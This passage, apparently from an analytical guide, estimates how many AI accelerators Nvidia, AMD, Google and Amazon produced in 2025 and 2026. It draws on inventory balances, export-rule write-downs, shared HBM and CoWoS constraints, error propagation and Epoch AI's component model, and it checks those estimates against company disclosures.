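On 25 January 2026, Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of work in progress and $8.8 billion of finished goods. To convert these values into a number of accelerators, an analyst first needs the share that belongs to data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI assumes 70 to 80%, in line with their share of revenue. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* is consistent with that range, as data-centre computing earned $51.3 billion of the quarter's $68.1 billion revenue, or 75%.

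The other assumptions below are also Epoch AI's central ones. Half of the raw materials are HBM. Of the units in progress, 80% are B300s, and 70% have entered packaging while the rest are only dies. The finished goods include 700,000 H200s, and 75% of the other finished accelerators are B300s.

| Class | Balance | GPU share (75%) | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $2.9 billion | HBM for 370,000 B300s |
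| Work in progress | $8.8 billion | $6.6 billion | 930,000 packages on the line, dies for another 400,000 |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.6 billion | 700,000 H200s and 620,000 Blackwells |

Only the last row contains finished accelerators, about 1.3 million. Adding the rows would count memory and dies as complete packages.

The 70% is a guess based on how long a chip spends at each stage. Epoch AI's first analysis used 50%, which would raise the number of units in progress from 1.3 million to 1.75 million but lower the number on the packaging line only slightly, from 930,000 to 875,000. The packaging number changes little because bare dies are so cheap that they account for little of the balance in either case. Estimates of how much CoWoS and HBM the work in progress has used are therefore much more reliable than estimates of how many logic dies it contains.

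CoWoS capacity provides a rough check on the balance-sheet estimate. If Nvidia had 58.5% of the wafers that entered TSMC's lines in the last eight weeks of 2025, with 16 packages per wafer and a 90% yield, about 1.05 million good packages would have been on the line, 13% more than the balance-sheet estimate. The check isn't fully independent, because the estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS share already includes an adjustment for inventory.

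If a package spends eight weeks on the line, nearly half of the packages there on the balance sheet date, 25 January, had entered since New Year. Epoch AI assigns all the packages on the line that day to the last quarter of 2025 and acknowledges that this may overstate the quarter's use of components.

For a strict upper limit, an analyst could assume that all $8.8 billion of finished goods were H200s, the cheapest of the three. That would be 2.5 million accelerators, almost twice the best estimate.

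The method works less well for AMD, which also sells processors for PCs and servers. Epoch AI assumes that accelerators make up between 15% and 70% of AMD's inventory. AMD had $2.5 billion of finished goods in March 2026, so its unsold accelerators could have cost between $0.4 billion and $1.8 billion. Adding AMD's work in progress from December to its sales for the first quarter of 2026 also risks double counting, because many of those chips are already included in the sales.

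### The H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell

Epoch AI divided Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down of H20 inventory by a production cost of roughly $2,900 per chip to estimate that the April 2025 export rule stranded 600,000 to 700,000 H20s. Separate reports gave the same range. Nvidia had been selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter, so the stranded stock equaled nearly two quarters of sales.

Nvidia's total H20 charge was larger, at $4.5 billion, because it also covered purchase obligations for parts and services that Nvidia could no longer use. Dividing the whole charge by $2,900 would give about 1.6 million H20s, more than twice the likely number.

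Few of the written-down chips seem to have sold. Nvidia reversed $180 million of the charge in the quarter to July 2025. If all of that came from selling written-down stock, Nvidia sold about 62,000 packages. The US government granted some export licences in August, but large orders "never materialized", according to a summary of Nvidia's November earnings call by VectorShift, a software company. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter covered by that call, and total sales under the licences later reached about $60 million. At an assumed price of $10,000 per package, $60 million is about 6,000 more packages.

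That leaves about 580,000 H20s, nine-tenths of the total, which Nvidia may have scrapped or may still hold. Once a company writes a chip down to zero, the chip no longer adds to the inventory balance, so later accounts can't show which happened. A chip balance would have to include any surviving H20s in its opening stock.

AMD had more success selling its own restricted chip, the MI308X. It wrote down $800 million of inventory in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed $360 million of that in the fourth after it received licences and sold some of the chips. A count based on sales would date those chips to late 2025, although AMD probably made them around the start of the year.

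The H20s were also finished well before the write-down. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia completed 47% of them between December 2024 and February 2025, so they would have been packaged in the last quarter of 2024. At 28 packages per wafer, these roughly 300,000 packages would have used about 11,000 CoWoS wafers, or roughly a tenth of TSMC's capacity that quarter. An analyst who left them out would have concluded that TSMC had spare capacity when it was nearly full.

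### The H200s in stock

According to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI, Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably to sell to China once the US allowed it. At $3,480 each, they cost about $2.4 billion to make. In its central case, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished 37% of them in the first half of the year, 45% in the third quarter and 18% in the fourth, but this split is little more than an informed guess.

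In February 2026, the US government licensed small sales of H200s to particular Chinese customers, on condition that the chips were first inspected in the United States. When Nvidia next reported on the licence, it had earned nothing from it and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. The $130 billion forecast in November 2026 still excluded China, according to Wraight.

It isn't clear where the H200s are now. Nvidia's finished-goods inventory fell to $6.9 billion in July 2026, which is still enough to include all 700,000. Nvidia may also have sold some of them outside China. It set aside $1.6 billion for inventory losses in the six months to July. If all of that were for H200s, it would cover at most 460,000 of them.

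Which of these happened doesn't affect a production count, because Nvidia had made the chips by the end of 2025. Including the H20s, about 1.3 million packages were still unsold then, equal to almost a quarter of Nvidia's estimated Blackwell output for 2025.

### More raw materials and fewer finished chips

Nvidia's inventory rose from $10.1 billion in January 2025 to $21.4 billion a year later, according to *NVIDIA Corporation, consolidated financial statements, FY2024 to FY2026*. Nvidia reported $25.8 billion for April 2026, and the balance reached $31.6 billion in July. The next table also gives each class of inventory in weeks, calculated by dividing its balance by that quarter's cost of revenue and multiplying by 13.

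| Class | January 2026 | Weeks | July 2026 | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | 2.9 | $11.3 billion | 6.1 |
| Work in progress | $8.8 billion | 6.7 | $13.4 billion | 7.2 |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | 6.7 | $6.9 billion | 3.7 |
| Total | $21.4 billion | 16.3 | $31.6 billion | 17.0 |

Work in progress grew about as fast as sales, which suggests production times didn't change much. Excluding H200s, finished goods in January were worth nearly five weeks of sales. If accelerators waited that long, the time from entering the packaging line to sale was closer to 13 weeks than 8. An analyst who uses the 8-week lag therefore has to account for finished stock separately, as Epoch AI does.

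Most of the growth in Nvidia's inventory was in raw materials. Raw materials and work in progress made up 78% of inventory in July, up from 42% a year earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*). Hsiao attributes the change to Nvidia buying scarce memory ahead of Vera Rubin.

Under the same assumptions, the raw materials in July included enough HBM for 1.1 million packages of 288 GB each. If Nvidia had paid the average price forecast for 2027, the same money would have bought enough for only 500,000, so rising prices can make the raw-materials balance grow much faster than the physical stock. Some of that balance may also be ordinary DRAM for the servers' central processors.

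### Why commitments are not production

Nvidia's supply commitments are far larger than its inventory and have grown much faster. They were $95.2 billion in January 2026, $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July. Shilov put them at $390 billion in November.

Nvidia expected only $92 billion of the July figure to fall due by January 2027, with $87 billion in the following fiscal year and $88 billion in the year after that. Dividing the whole figure by the cost of a Blackwell would therefore overstate near-term production, giving about 42 million packages, nearly eight times Nvidia's estimated output for 2025. Even the $92 billion is almost twice what Nvidia's products would cost over six months at the July rate.

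Nvidia describes the commitments as mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, so much of the money isn't for finished parts. Nvidia has also signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand their substrate capacity. A factory that Nvidia helps pay for in 2026 may not supply substrates until later.

Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places firm orders. Even a firm order may not result in a finished accelerator, as the H20 charge showed. In July 2026, Nvidia still had $2.1 billion set aside for purchases it did not expect to need.

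Commitments don't set a ceiling on future production either, because Nvidia can sign more, and the total more than doubled between April and July. Commitments are useful mainly as a sign of which inputs Nvidia expects to be scarce.

### Google and Amazon

Google's and Amazon's accounts contain no comparable figures. Outside partners manage the manufacturing of both companies' accelerators, so finished chips that haven't been delivered don't appear on either company's balance sheet. Some may be in the inventory of partners such as Broadcom, mixed with networking chips and other products.

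In its first analysis, Epoch AI assumed that both companies put their chips straight into use, and warned that this probably understated how many components they had consumed. Its later method assigned two-thirds of the packaging for chips shipped in the first quarter of 2026 to 2025, so Epoch AI had to estimate those shipments. It extended the trend in Amazon's Trainium2 shipments, which grew from 210,000 to 335,000 a quarter during 2025, and got 390,000, plus or minus 30%.

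The estimate for Google started from Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue, less 40% for networking, with 85% of the rest assumed to come from TPUs. This gave 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000. The TPUs packaged for Google in the last quarter of 2025 could therefore include 174,000 to 419,000 that Google had not yet received.

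## Combining the inputs and carrying the uncertainty through

The TPUs and Blackwells on TSMC's lines at the end of 2025 competed for the same packaging capacity and for HBM from the same three companies. Calculating a separate ceiling for each product counts those inputs twice, because the same wafer area or memory stack can't be used for both. To bound several products together, an analyst has to divide the shared inputs among them, then work out how far errors in the estimates could shift the combined bound.

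### Several products, one supply

For several products, the minimum rule becomes a linear programme, a standard method for finding the largest total that a set of limits allows:

maximise x₁ + x₂ + …

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … ≤ Sᵢ for every input i

Here x₁ is the number of packages of the first product, aᵢ₁ is the amount of input i that each package needs, and Sᵢ is the supply of input i. The next table applies this to Nvidia's H200 and B200, using invented supplies for one quarter. It assumes 44 good compute dies per logic wafer and no packaging losses.

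| Input | Supply | One H200 needs | One B200 needs | Ceiling, all H200 | Ceiling, all B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks | 6,000,000 | 6 | 8 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 45,000 | 1/28 | 1/16 | 1,260,000 | 720,000 |
| Logic wafers | 40,000 | 1/44 | 1/22 | 1,760,000 | 880,000 |

HBM limits an all-H200 quarter to 1 million packages, and CoWoS limits an all-B200 quarter to 720,000. Adding the two ceilings gives 1.72 million, which no mix of the two products can reach. A mix of 168,000 H200s and 624,000 B200s uses up both the HBM supply and the CoWoS capacity.

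| Product mix | Packages | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All H200 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 million |
| 168,000 H200s and 624,000 B200s | 792,000 | 1.59 million |
| All B200 | 720,000 | 1.64 million |

The bound therefore depends on the product mix and on which quantity the analyst is bounding. In this quarter, HBM limits the number of packages and CoWoS limits computing power, so extra HBM would allow more packages without raising the maximum computing power.

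Knowing part of the mix tightens the bound. If the analyst knows that Nvidia made at least 500,000 B200s, that accounts for 4 million stacks. The other 2 million are enough for 333,000 H200s, so the ceiling falls from 1 million packages to 833,000.

A US rule of January 2026 allowed H200 exports to China only if they didn't reduce the supply for American customers. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculated how many B200s each H200 displaces. Both chips use the same eight-die HBM3E stacks, six in an H200 and eight in a B200. If the supply of stacks is fixed, each H200 displaces 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast at 8-bit precision, so each H200 displaces about 1.7 times the computing power it provides.

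IFP describes these figures as maximum trade-offs because they assume that HBM supply can't grow. They also assume that HBM runs out first. In the example above, a company making only B200s runs out of CoWoS first, so its first 168,000 H200s displace only 57,000 B200s per 100,000 H200s. The rate rises to 75,000 once HBM becomes the limit, and would be 50,000 if logic wafers were the limit.

The trade-off between other pairs of products also depends on which input is limiting. Chiam and colleagues calculate that 5% of the 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would make about 0.1 million Rubins or 0.3 million TPU v7s. Rounding exaggerates this three-to-one ratio, and their larger example of 25% gives about two TPUs per Rubin. But each package has eight HBM stacks, so if stacks were the limit and both products could use the same ones, making one more Rubin would mean making one fewer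 TPU.

Rubin uses HBM4 and the TPU v7 uses HBM3E, so a stack made for one can't be used in the other. IFP calls competition for identical parts "unit rivalry" and competition for the equipment that makes them "capacity rivalry". Which one applies depends on the length of the period. HBM makers negotiate volumes roughly 6 to 12 months ahead, so the supply of each type of stack is nearly fixed within a quarter. Over a longer period they can switch from eight-die to twelve-die stacks, so the analyst should count DRAM dies instead of stacks. An H200 needs 48 dies and a B300 needs 96, so 100,000 H200s would displace 50,000 B300s. If there is any doubt about which kind of rivalry applies, an upper bound should assume that makers can switch.

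The programme also needs a separate limit for each packaging route. Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s in early 2026, and IFP and Chiam et al. both report that it turned to Amkor to package H200s for China. Those chips may have taken little of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but they used HBM that could have gone into as many as 187,500 B200s.

### Errors within one chain

Each ceiling is the product of several estimates. For the CoWoS calculation, suppose the error is 10% for total capacity, 7% for Nvidia's share, 3% for packaging yield and 10% for the number of packages per wafer. These are illustrative standard deviations, so each estimate is within that distance of the truth about two-thirds of the time. If the errors are independent, the analyst adds their squares and takes the square root:

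√(10² + 7² + 3² + 10²) ≈ 16%

The four errors combine to 16%, less than their sum of 30%, because independent errors partly cancel. For the earlier best estimate of 5.4 million Blackwells in 2025, this gives a 90% range of about 4.0 to 6.8 million.

The largest individual errors account for most of the combined error. Knowing the packaging yield exactly would lower the combined error only from 16.1% to 15.8%, while knowing the number of packages per wafer would lower it to 12.6%. For Blackwell, Huang's film largely settles the package count. After that, a better capacity figure would help most.

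### Why expected output is below the lowest estimate

Suppose HBM and CoWoS supplies would each allow an estimated 5 million packages, with a standard deviation of 0.5 million. An output estimate of 5 million would be too high, because the smaller supply limits output. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one supply is lower than estimated.

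For two independent normal estimates with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ:

expected minimum = μ − σ ÷ √π ≈ μ − 0.56σ

In this example, expected output is 4.72 million packages. Sarwate (2009) derived 1 ÷ √π as the expected value of the larger of two standard normal variables, and by symmetry the smaller averages the same distance below the mean. With a third equally scarce input, *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* implies a gap of 0.85σ, which lowers expected output to 4.58 million.

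The gap nearly disappears when one input is clearly the scarcest. *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009) gives Clark's 1961 formula, which also covers unequal means. If CoWoS allowed 6 million packages and HBM 5 million, expected output would be 4.97 million. The correction matters most when several inputs are short at once, as Chen reported in September 2026.

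A simulation makes the correction automatically if it takes the minimum within each run. An analyst who instead takes the smallest of the inputs' central values will get a best estimate that is too high. An upper bound doesn't need the correction, because lower average output doesn't reduce the most that could have been made.

### When the errors are correlated

Errors in different inputs often have a common cause. The same packaging yield appears in the logic, CoWoS and HBM ceilings, so an error in it shifts all three. Several news articles may repeat one analyst's capacity figure. TSMC plans its CoWoS lines around its 3 nm supply, so an analyst who misjudges TSMC's expansion could get both CoWoS capacity and 3 nm supply wrong in the same direction.

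Positive correlation between the inputs widens the error of their product, because their errors are less likely to cancel, but it narrows the gap between the expected minimum and the mean. For two estimates with the same mean, the same standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, that gap is σ√((1 − ρ) ÷ π).

| Correlation between errors | Error of the four-part chain | Expected minimum of two 5-million ceilings |
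|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 4.72 million |
| 0.5 | 24% | 4.80 million |
| 1 | 30% | 5.00 million |

Adding up four quarters also doesn't average out an error they share, such as a wrong HBM price. Sea-level projections raise a similar problem because warming both expands the oceans and melts land ice. The IPCC (2007) linked these contributions by treating temperature rise and thermal expansion as perfectly correlated in its simulation, which widened the range for the total.

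Some errors are negatively correlated. Nvidia's total computing revenue is public, so an analyst who assigns too much of it to the B200 must assign too little to other products, and the errors partly cancel in the total.

### Intervals and 90% ranges

Analysts commonly express the remaining uncertainty in one of two ways. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest and highest possible values of each input to get the lowest and highest possible results. If every input is inside its interval, the result must be inside the final one, however the errors are correlated. A simulation assigns each input a probability distribution, draws from the distributions thousands of times and reports a range, such as the middle 90% of results.

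This table gives both for Nvidia's Blackwell packages in 2025, assuming steady growth in CoWoS capacity. The limits for share and yield are illustrative.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 600,000 | 645,000 | 690,000 |
| Nvidia's share | 50% | 58.5% | 70% |
| Packages per wafer | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Packages, by interval arithmetic | 3.8 million | 5.4 million | 7.7 million |
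| Packages, 90% range from simulation | 4.8 million | – | 6.4 million |

The last row assumes independent triangular distributions, in which the central value is the most likely and the probability falls linearly to zero at each end. The range is narrower because the three uncertain inputs are rarely all near their highest or lowest values at once.

Only the 7.7 million figure is a bound. Even if the simulation's assumptions are exactly right, actual production has a 5% chance of exceeding 6.4 million. Over 20 independent quarters, production would have a 64% chance of exceeding the equivalent figure at least once.

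The interval is only as reliable as its ends, though. Epoch AI gives its inputs as a median with 5th and 95th percentiles. The $17,000 used earlier as the lowest plausible price of a 3 nm wafer is a 5th percentile, so a wafer bound based on that price isn't certain, because Epoch AI estimates a 5% chance that the true average is lower.

If each of three inputs has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, the chance that at least one does is at most 15%, however the inputs are correlated. The product of the three high values is therefore a ceiling with at least 85% confidence. Raising that confidence to 95% would require high values that each have at most a 1.7% chance of being exceeded.

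### Epoch AI's component model

The most detailed public attempt to put all three inputs together is Epoch AI's model of the chip components that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in 2024 and 2025. It has four steps:

1. Take the number of each chip sold in each quarter, mostly estimated from revenue and prices.
2. Move those chips back to the quarter that used their inputs, and add chips and parts that the companies had in stock or had written off.
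3. Convert the chips into logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and dollars of HBM, allowing for losses.
4. Divide the amounts used by estimates of total supply.

Step 3 runs the formulas from the first section in reverse, but counts HBM in dollars instead of stacks. With this reference's earlier assumptions and a 90% packaging yield, a million B300s need about 50,500 logic wafers, 69,400 CoWoS wafers and $4.3 billion of HBM. That is 1.3% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2025, 11% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 12% of the HBM market.

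Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reporting the median with a 90% range. In its first analysis, Epoch AI used triangular distributions and drew every input independently, including prices, yields, capacity, lags and the accelerator share of inventories. Independent draws leave out the common causes described above, so the ranges are probably somewhat too narrow.

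| Input | Four designers, 2025 | First analysis, 2025 | Nvidia alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | about 87% | over 90% | 58.5% |
| HBM, by value | about 90% | over 90% | 69.3% |
| Advanced logic wafers | about 10% | about 12% | 7.4% |

The two analyses differ partly because they measure supply over different periods. The first compared chips sold in 2025 with the inputs available about eight weeks earlier, estimated at 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. The later one used supply for the calendar year, estimated at 645,000 wafers and $35 billion of HBM. That change alone would lower a 93% share of CoWoS to 87%.

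Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a third logic figure, about 11% for 2024 and 2025, while the methodology gives only 7.1% for 2024. These differences don't change the overall picture, but they show that an estimate can move by a percentage point or more because of choices that a simulation may not vary.

Epoch AI also estimates that the total cost of the four designers' components rose from $22.0 billion in 2024 to $52.1 billion in 2025, of which HBM was 60% and CoWoS 16%. Cost is a poor guide to scarcity, since CoWoS was the scarcest input at the start of 2025 even though it was one of the cheaper parts of an accelerator.

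### A consistency test

Because the model starts from sales, it can't provide an independent count, but it can test whether a count is possible. Epoch AI lists this test as one of the model's purposes.

The test detects overcounting much better than undercounting. The four designers accounted for 90% of HBM in 2025, so with the same mix of products they could have made at most 11% more chips before memory ran out. CoWoS would have allowed 15% more. A sales count 30% too high would therefore have implied more HBM and CoWoS than existed. But if Epoch AI had counted 10% fewer chips, the shares would have been 81% of HBM and 78% of CoWoS, and neither would have looked wrong.

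In some quarters, even the central estimates leave almost no spare supply. For the first quarter of 2025, the interpolated capacity is about 125,000 CoWoS wafers, so a 99% share leaves only about 1,250. Epoch AI's year-end ranges allow 116,000 to 133,000 wafers for that quarter. This uncertainty is several times larger than the amount left over, which helps explain why use exceeds supply in many of the simulation's runs. For HBM, the estimated share reached 92% in the third quarter of 2025 and 97% in the fourth. The 97% figure depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory Epoch AI assigns to the fourth quarter.

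Runs in which use exceeds actual supply can't be right, so an analyst could discard them. The remaining runs would tend to have lower sales counts, better yields and larger supplies, but the discarded runs would not show which of the three inputs was wrong.

Epoch AI's estimates of component use can also be checked against outside estimates. JP Morgan put AMD's CoWoS use in 2025 at 52,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's 55,000. For Google, Epoch AI's 81,000 agrees with about 80,000 from Global Semi Research, a research firm, but JP Morgan's figure is 96,000. JP Morgan counts everything that Broadcom orders, so its figure may include chips for Meta.

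The supply half of the model doesn't depend on chip sales, so an analyst can use it to bound future production. It is less useful for recent production because, as of late November 2026, the Epoch AI data ended with the last quarter of 2025.

### What a residual can show

A residual is the estimated supply of an input minus the use attributed to known products. The residual for CoWoS in 2025 is about 84,000 wafers. A residual can include idle capacity, other companies' use, errors in the estimates and, according to Epoch AI, parts held by suppliers and manufacturing partners.

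A large residual can occur even when plants are busy. Accelerators took only a small share of logic wafers, but Epoch AI notes that the factories were heavily used and that accelerator designers could have obtained more wafers by outbidding other customers.

Subtracting one large estimate from another also magnifies the errors. If CoWoS supply and use each had an independent error of 10%, the 84,000 wafers would have a standard deviation of about 85,000, and use would have a 16% chance of appearing to exceed supply. Epoch AI puts that chance at about 0% for the year as a whole, which implies much smaller errors. Its 5% chance for HBM implies a combined error of about $2.1 billion, or 6% of the market, if the errors are roughly normally distributed. Both probabilities would be higher if shared causes raised the estimate of use and lowered the estimate of supply.

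Even so, the annual residuals are probably real, and large quarterly changes can be informative. For example, the jump in the HBM residual in late 2024 coincided with Chinese stockpiling. A small residual is harder to interpret because it could mean either that the four designers used nearly all the supply or that the model overestimated their production and so obscured someone else's.

To find the most that other companies could have made, an analyst should subtract the lowest plausible known use from the highest plausible supply. If CoWoS supply in 2025 was at most 690,000 wafers and the four designers used at least 505,000 (10% below the central estimate), up to 185,000 wafers were available to everyone else. That is enough for 3 million Blackwell-sized packages, compared with 1.3 million using the central estimates of supply and use.

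## Checking the estimates against what companies disclosed

A company's own count is a better test of an estimate than agreement between analysts, who may share the same mistake about CoWoS use. Such counts are rare, and the two most useful are Nvidia's October 2025 totals of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwell packages (the 6 million on its slide were dies) and Amazon's February 2026 count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Compared with these counts, the early Hopper forecasts were too low, a late-2024 Blackwell forecast was too high, and Epoch AI's estimates were wrong by 8% to 80%.

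### What Nvidia's totals leave out

Nvidia's totals cover shipments outside China. In the transcript of *NVIDIA at GTC October*, Huang first excluded "China and Asia" and then only China. Epoch AI reads the figures as excluding only China. To compare the totals with a production bound, an analyst has to add the chips Nvidia made for China and those it hadn't sold.

| Hopper and Blackwell packages made by October 2025 | Millions |
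|---|---|
| Hoppers in Nvidia's total | 4.0 |
| Blackwells in Nvidia's total | 3.0 |
| H20s sold in China | 1.4 |
| H20s left unsold by the export rule | 0.65 |
| H200s in stock | 0.6 |
| Sum | about 9.6 |

The third row adds about 1 million H20s in 2024, a Reuters figure that Epoch AI cites, to the number implied by $4.6 billion of sales in spring 2025 at roughly $11,400 each. The last row relies on Epoch AI's guess that Nvidia had finished 82% of its H200 stock by the end of September. Including H800s, an earlier Hopper version for China, would raise the sum.

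Nvidia's disclosure therefore leaves out more than a quarter of the packages. An upper bound of 8 million would have been consistent with the disclosure, even though Nvidia had probably made more than 8 million.

### Early Hopper forecasts were too low

In July 2023, Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to reach more than 400,000 H100s a quarter but didn't say when. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023* reports that in August the Financial Times, citing insiders linked to Nvidia and TSMC, put shipments for all of 2023 at about 550,000. The newspaper then reported that Nvidia planned 1.5 to 2 million for 2024, a figure that *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024*, also from Tom's Hardware, attributes to three people familiar with the plan.

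If Nvidia had sold the forecast 550,000 Hoppers in 2023 and 2 million in 2024, it would have needed to sell another 1.45 million outside China by October 2025 to reach its disclosed total. At $25,600 each, Epoch AI's average price for 2025, those would have brought in $37 billion, a third of Nvidia's computing revenue from February to October. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper's share was only 15 to 20% in the first half of the year, so at least one of the two forecasts was too low.

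Revenue suggests that both were. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from data-centre computing in the fiscal year to January 2025. Subtracting $11 billion for Blackwell and 13% of the total for H20s leaves $78 billion, enough for 2.4 to 3.1 million Hoppers at Epoch AI's prices of $25,000 to $32,000. For the previous year, the H100's share of revenue is less certain because Nvidia was still selling many A100s. A share of 60 to 80% would mean 760,000 to 1 million H100s.

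The Financial Times may have described Nvidia's plans correctly, but Nvidia and its suppliers could still expand them, as TSMC did with its CoWoS capacity. Tom's Hardware added a small production bound to the 2024 story. At 65 dies per wafer, 2 million H100s would need about 31,000 logic wafers, a fifth of one month's output from TSMC's 5 nm lines. Nvidia could therefore get enough silicon for its target, but the calculation couldn't show that the target was too low.

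One estimate from 2023 was probably too high. The research firm Omdia reported that Nvidia had shipped 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shipping 900 Tons of H100 AI GPUs This Quarter* converts that to 300,000 units, at about 3 kg each. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from May to July was a little over $10 billion, of which perhaps $8.5 billion came from computing. At $27,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for that year, 300,000 H100s would account for $8.1 billion, leaving only about $0.4 billion for A100s and the versions made for China.

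The weight method has other problems. Omdia didn't explain how it obtained the weight, and an average of 4 kg instead of 3 would lower the count to 225,000. If "tons" meant US tons, the count would be 272,000 even at 3 kg.

### Blackwell in 2025

In late 2024, one forecast put Nvidia's 2025 sales at 6.5 to 7 million GPUs, including about 5 million Blackwells, based partly on TSMC's expected CoWoS-L output. Nvidia disclosed 3 million Blackwells. Adding 800,000 to 900,000 for November and December and subtracting perhaps 200,000 sold in 2024 gives about 3.6 million for 2025, more than a quarter below the 5 million forecast. Counting the two dies in each package separately gives 7.2 million, which doesn't match the forecast either.

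Packaging failures had delayed Blackwell's start, but some of the gap comes from when chips are counted. A forecast based on packaging includes chips as soon as TSMC makes them, and Nvidia still had an estimated 620,000 finished Blackwells in stock in January 2026.

A production rate from the middle of the year fits the disclosure better. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call gives about 1,000 racks a week. With 72 packages per rack, that is 936,000 packages a quarter. At $33,000 each, they would bring in $31 billion, compared with Nvidia's average computing revenue of $37 billion a quarter between February and October. But this was the rate at one moment, and multiplying it by 52 would have overstated the year's production.

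Epoch AI's revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the period that Nvidia's totals cover. The Hopper estimate is 8% too high and the Blackwell estimate is 15% too low. The combined total is 6.84 million packages, only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million, because revenue that the model wrongly assigns to one generation is missing from the other. In H100-equivalents the errors don't cancel as well, and the total is about 7% too low.

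Epoch AI suggests that it may have divided revenue wrongly between chip generations or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. Wrongly divided revenue can't explain the whole gap. At the model's average price of about $39,400, 3 million Blackwells would have earned $118 billion. Nvidia's computing revenue from February to October 2025 and the $11 billion it earned from Blackwell in the previous quarter add up to $122 billion. Subtracting $4.6 billion for H20s leaves about $117 billion, so nothing would remain for the H100s and H200s that Nvidia was still selling.

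The average price was therefore probably lower. Blackwell revenue in the model is about $100 billion, or $33,400 for each of 3 million packages. Huang may also have counted some chips before Nvidia recorded the revenue from them.

### Would a CoWoS bound have held?

Nvidia's Blackwell total also provides a check on the CoWoS method. If Blackwell packaging began in October 2024 and each package took at least six weeks to reach a customer, everything Nvidia shipped by the end of October 2025 must have entered TSMC's lines by mid-September. At the top of Epoch AI's capacity ranges, the lines could have started about 556,000 wafers between those dates. If Nvidia had 70% of those wafers, with 16 Blackwells on each and no failures, it could have shipped at most 6.2 million packages.

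The disclosed figure falls within the bound, but the bound is twice as high, so it couldn't have ruled out the mistaken reading that Huang's slide showed 6 million packages.

Subtracting the Hoppers packaged on the same lines would have lowered the Blackwell ceiling to 5.3 million, enough to reject 6 million if the Hopper estimates were roughly right. Over the period, Nvidia probably packaged about 650,000 H20s that it couldn't sell, 570,000 H200s for stock and 330,000 H200s that it sold in early 2025. At 28 per wafer, these chips used about 55,000 wafers.

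### What Nvidia has disclosed since

Nvidia didn't update the totals in its prepared remarks on either the *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) or the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). It now divides data-centre revenue mainly by type of customer. In May it still gave a figure for computing revenue, which was $60 billion. In August it reported $89 billion in data-centre revenue and 18% growth in networking, which implies about $71 billion for computing.

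Nvidia's computing revenue from November 2025 through July 2026 was about $183 billion, including $51.3 billion in the quarter to January. That equals 4.2 million packages at $43,000 each, or 5 million at $36,500. If nearly all the revenue came from Blackwells, Nvidia would have shipped 7.2 to 8 million of them in total by July. Huang's forecast of 10 million Blackwell and Rubin packages by the end of 2026 looks achievable, since Shilov reports total revenue of $115.8 billion for August to October alone. However, a much higher price for Rubin would mean fewer packages for the same revenue.

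Nvidia also said on the August call that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, which is under $890 million. At $22,000 each, that is at most about 40,000 packages, compared with the 700,000 that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025.

Other recent GPU counts describe plans, so they don't belong in a production count. Nvidia said in May that Amazon's cloud business would add more than a million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, and in August it announced 2 million more by July 2028. In late 2025 its finance chief said that projects announced in a single quarter amounted to 5 million GPUs, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*. If the 5 million are packages, that is more than all the Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by then.

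### Trainium2: from 2.5 million to 1.4 million

Epoch AI made a much larger error with Amazon's chips. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2s. A month later Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

The original estimate started from Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two of the sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million Trainium2s between them. It then had to estimate how many were elsewhere. Its methodology still includes a version of the calculation:

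total = chips at the two sites ÷ their share of Anthropic's chips ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s

Epoch AI assumes 70 to 85% for the first share and 60 to 90% for the second. Its estimate is 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure falls inside that range, but Epoch AI's first published estimate of 2.5 million was 80% too high.

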